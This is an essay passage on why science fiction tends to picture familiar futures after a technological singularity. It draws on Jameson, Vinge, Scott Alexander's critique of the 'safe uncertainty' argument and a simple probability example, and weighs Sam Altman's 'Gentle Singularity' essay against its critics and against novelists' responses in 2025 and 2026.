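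The weakness of Jameson's theory is that almost any novel can be made to fit it. He says that even pictures of the future that seem complete prove impoverished on closer inspection. A critic who looks hard enough can find something familiar in any book by a human, so it is hard to say what novel would count against the theory. Jameson comes closest to an exception with *Roadside Picnic*, by the Russian brothers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, in which people smuggle alien objects that no scientist can explain out of a forbidden zone. He admires it for letting readers briefly glimpse a utopian hope that it can't depict.

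In 1983, Vinge concluded that a writer who wanted human beings in charge of a distant future had to destroy a good deal of the present first. *Jumpstarting the Future with Fredric Jameson*, a later paper, raises the concern that people can hardly imagine a future that neither prolongs the present nor destroys it. A mathematician and a Marxist critic thus leave novelists with strikingly similar choices, though for very different reasons.

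### From "we cannot know" to "it will be like now"

Whatever causes familiar futures, appealing to Vinge doesn't justify them. An author might argue that since nobody can know what the world after a singularity will be like, they may as well assume that it will be like the present. But if nobody knows anything about that world, nobody knows that it will have offices or other familiar features.

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander criticized the similar argument that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He was replying to the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody could foresee the effects of fire or the printing press, and that people should go ahead with AI. Alexander asked readers to imagine astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, but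 this would hardly be a reason to relax. Cowen did not expect a familiar future, since he thought AI would upset most people's plans. But not knowing what will happen is no more a reason to expect a future much like the present than it is to expect that things will be fine.

A familiar future depends on many assumptions. Suppose that ten features of life matter to a novelist, such as families, money, nations and paid work. Alexander recommends assigning a 50 percent probability to a statement when a person is totally uncertain about it. If each feature has a 50 percent chance of surviving the singularity, independently of the others, the chance that all ten survive is 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 1,024, the same as for any other combination of survivals and losses.

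An author might reasonably think that long-lasting features are more likely to survive than to change. If each has a 60 percent chance of surviving, the chance that all ten survive rises to 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 1 in 165. The familiar future is then more likely than any other single combination, which may be why it feels like the safe choice. But on average four of the ten features will have changed, and an author who keeps them all will be wrong about at least one more than 99 percent of the time. To represent this uncertainty, an author would change about four features without claiming to know which four will change.

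The example shows that a future can be the best single guess and still be very unlikely. It doesn't establish that the familiar future has a 1 in 165 chance, because the choice of ten features is arbitrary, and Alexander warns that people can make any outcome look unlikely by listing enough alternatives. The example applies equally to authors who insist on a particular strange future, since ignorance gives us no more reason to expect minds made of light than to expect offices.

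In *Against "Nothing Ever Happens"*, Zucker accepts that expecting things to stay the same is a reasonable default for most questions on most days, but says it fails when a situation has no relevant precedent. The default works because the causes that kept things the same yesterday are usually still present today. After a singularity in Vinge's sense, humans would no longer be the most capable minds deciding what happens, so the most important of those causes would be gone.

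### Conventions and museums

A novelist can better defend the familiar parts of a future by treating them as a convention rather than a forecast. Audiences accept that Shakespeare's Romans speak English without concluding that real Romans did. An author can likewise use present-day jobs and marriages to make a posthuman story readable, provided that readers can tell which parts are a convention. Doctorow signals this outside his fiction by comparing his singularity stories to romance novels. In *Brain Wave*, Poul Anderson tells readers that he is translating a few syllables and gestures into ordinary conversation.

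The convention becomes misleading when an author presents it as realistic extrapolation. If an author carefully works out the physics of starships but gives their crews the office politics of the author's own decade, readers may think the author worked out both. A single sentence about why people still work in offices would often correct this.

That sentence could also turn the familiar setting into a real prediction. In two stories, the world looks familiar because somebody powerful wants it to. In the novel *Transcension*, Broderick has a superhuman intelligence offer everyone the chance to become an upload in what he called a "superior, highly gratifying form of retro-reality", according to Locus' *Damien Broderick* (2005). Most people accept. In the film *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in a simulation of the late twentieth century for the machines' own benefit.

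Under this defense, one decision could preserve families, money and nations together. Their survival would then no longer be independent, and a world that keeps all ten features might be fairly likely. But the author now has to explain who would make that decision and why. This requires predicting what superhuman minds, or the people who control them, will want, so an author who uses this defense can't also claim total ignorance. A preserved world would also be familiar only from inside, just as a museum village has a working blacksmith but depends on ticket sales and a parking lot.

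### "The Gentle Singularity"

In June 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the takeoff had begun and predicted that much of ordinary life would survive it. He thought the 2030s might not be wildly different in the most important ways, because people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. But he expected the decade to differ wildly from any earlier time in other very important ways. People might go from solving high-energy physics one year to starting to colonize space the next. Some would probably connect their brains to computers, while many would "choose to live their lives in much the same way".

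Altman explains the familiarity of his future without appealing to Vinge's wall. His main reasons are that people adapt to almost anything and that they care about one another much more than they care about machines. He admits that it is hard to imagine what people will have discovered by 2035, but he doesn't infer from this that life will stay the same.

Altman's purpose is another likely explanation. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* reads his essay as partly an attempt to persuade, whose title suggests that the change will be manageable and even mundane. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, suspected that Altman meant it to discourage regulation. Altman's company sells the technology, so he has an interest in describing a future that doesn't frighten people. That is a reason to check his arguments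 carefully, but it doesn't make them wrong.

Zvi found the prediction about families and lakes almost empty, because people in 1000 BCE loved their families and swam too. By that standard, the Bronze Age was not wildly different from today. The prediction excludes some futures, such as those in which everyone is dead or has become an upload that no longer cares about swimming in lakes. But it is far too weak to support the more specific impression the essay gives of a recognizable society with jobs, purchases and careers.

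For that, Altman relies mainly on the observation that wonders soon become routine, and he predicts that living through the singularity will feel "impressive but manageable". This may be true, but a world can feel normal to the people in it without resembling ours. Egan's citizens find it normal to live as software and edit their own values. Altman himself says that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many modern jobs were fake, although the people who do them find them ordinary. If future jobs will look as strange to us as ours would to the farmer, the future will not be familiar in the sense that matters to a novelist.

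Altman's remark that many people will choose to live as before is a better argument, because it is a version of the preservation defense. But it depends on whether they will be able to, since they would need an income, somewhere to live and a government that still listens to them. Zvi compares declining to connect to the machines with refusing to own a phone or a computer, in a world where those devices also compete with people for jobs. He asks whether Altman has a model of a society with superintelligence in which humans still do mostly what they do now.

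Chess gives each of them some support. For a while, people working with chess programs could beat the programs alone, but eventually the human partners added nothing. This counts against the expectation that people will stay useful by working alongside AI. However, people still pay to watch humans play each other, which fits Altman's point about caring for one another. Some familiar work could survive because customers want a person to do it, though there may not be enough of it for everyone.

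Altman says that for a good outcome, developers would first have to get AI systems to reliably pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. If both happened, people might well have the power to preserve what they liked about their lives. His forecast of a familiar future therefore depends on these conditions, and he gives very little reason to expect them to be met, though he does give reasons to want them met.

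The essay's prediction that 2026 would bring systems that could work out new insights came true with results such as the Jacobian counterexample. In July of that year, Altman said on a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). In Altman's version, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the transformation begins while people are still in control and daily life seems normal. If so, life stays familiar at first simply because of how Altman uses the word "singularity". Vinge used it for the arrival of minds smarter than people in every way, and we can't learn what happens after that from an ordinary summer in 2026.

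### Writing about AI in 2025 and 2026

Altman's critics sometimes treat his essays as bad fiction. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) compared many of his statements to "a teenager's first sci-fi novel" and blamed too much *Star Trek*. In a critical paper, Grba (2025), an artist and researcher in Belgrade, argues that speculation about superintelligence and the singularity influences computer science, the AI industry and political debate, and counts science fiction among the subjects that need examining. If executives get some of their expectations from novels, and novelists then write about the executives' products, both groups may agree about the future without good evidence.

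Some novelists have stopped writing science fiction. The American writer S. Andrew Swann, who began with six science fiction novels, explained around 2025 that it was becoming "too hard for me to posit a realistic future", because events were likely to overtake a book before it was finished. This is the same complaint Stross made about near-future fiction, and it concerns the speed of change rather than minds that nobody can understand. Swann now writes fantasy set in the present and can state the year in the text, so that later readers will not mistake the setting for a failed prediction. For a reissue of the novel *TeeK*, Swann added a date in the 1990s instead of updating the references, which is about the simplest way to mark a familiar setting honestly.

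Kirkus Reviews, in recent advice on writing science fiction in the age of AI, recommends today's debates about AI as inspiration for both near and far futures. It also tells authors that if they can imagine the inner life of a starship captain who belongs to a hive mind, they can imagine why somebody would want a machine to write a résumé. Vinge would have thought the captain's inner life much harder to imagine. The advice is sound for creating sympathetic characters, but an author who follows it in a story set a thousand years from now will probably depict the world of 2026.

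Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has tried to make the future feel less familiar. In *Import AI 458*, from May 2026, he described the vertigo he feels when he looks at a graph of AI systems' scores on more than 40 tests (Clark, 2026). Because other people see only lines going up, he listed achievements instead, from a bar exam in 2023 to a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 and the discovery of new flaws in software. He told readers he wanted them to feel "the future implied by it", and the same issue includes a short story about the singularity. Clark and Altman each helped to found a company that builds these systems, and they have watched the same progress, yet Clark stresses vertigo and Altman stresses lakes. They can probably foresee much the same things, so the difference must come largely from what each wants readers to feel.
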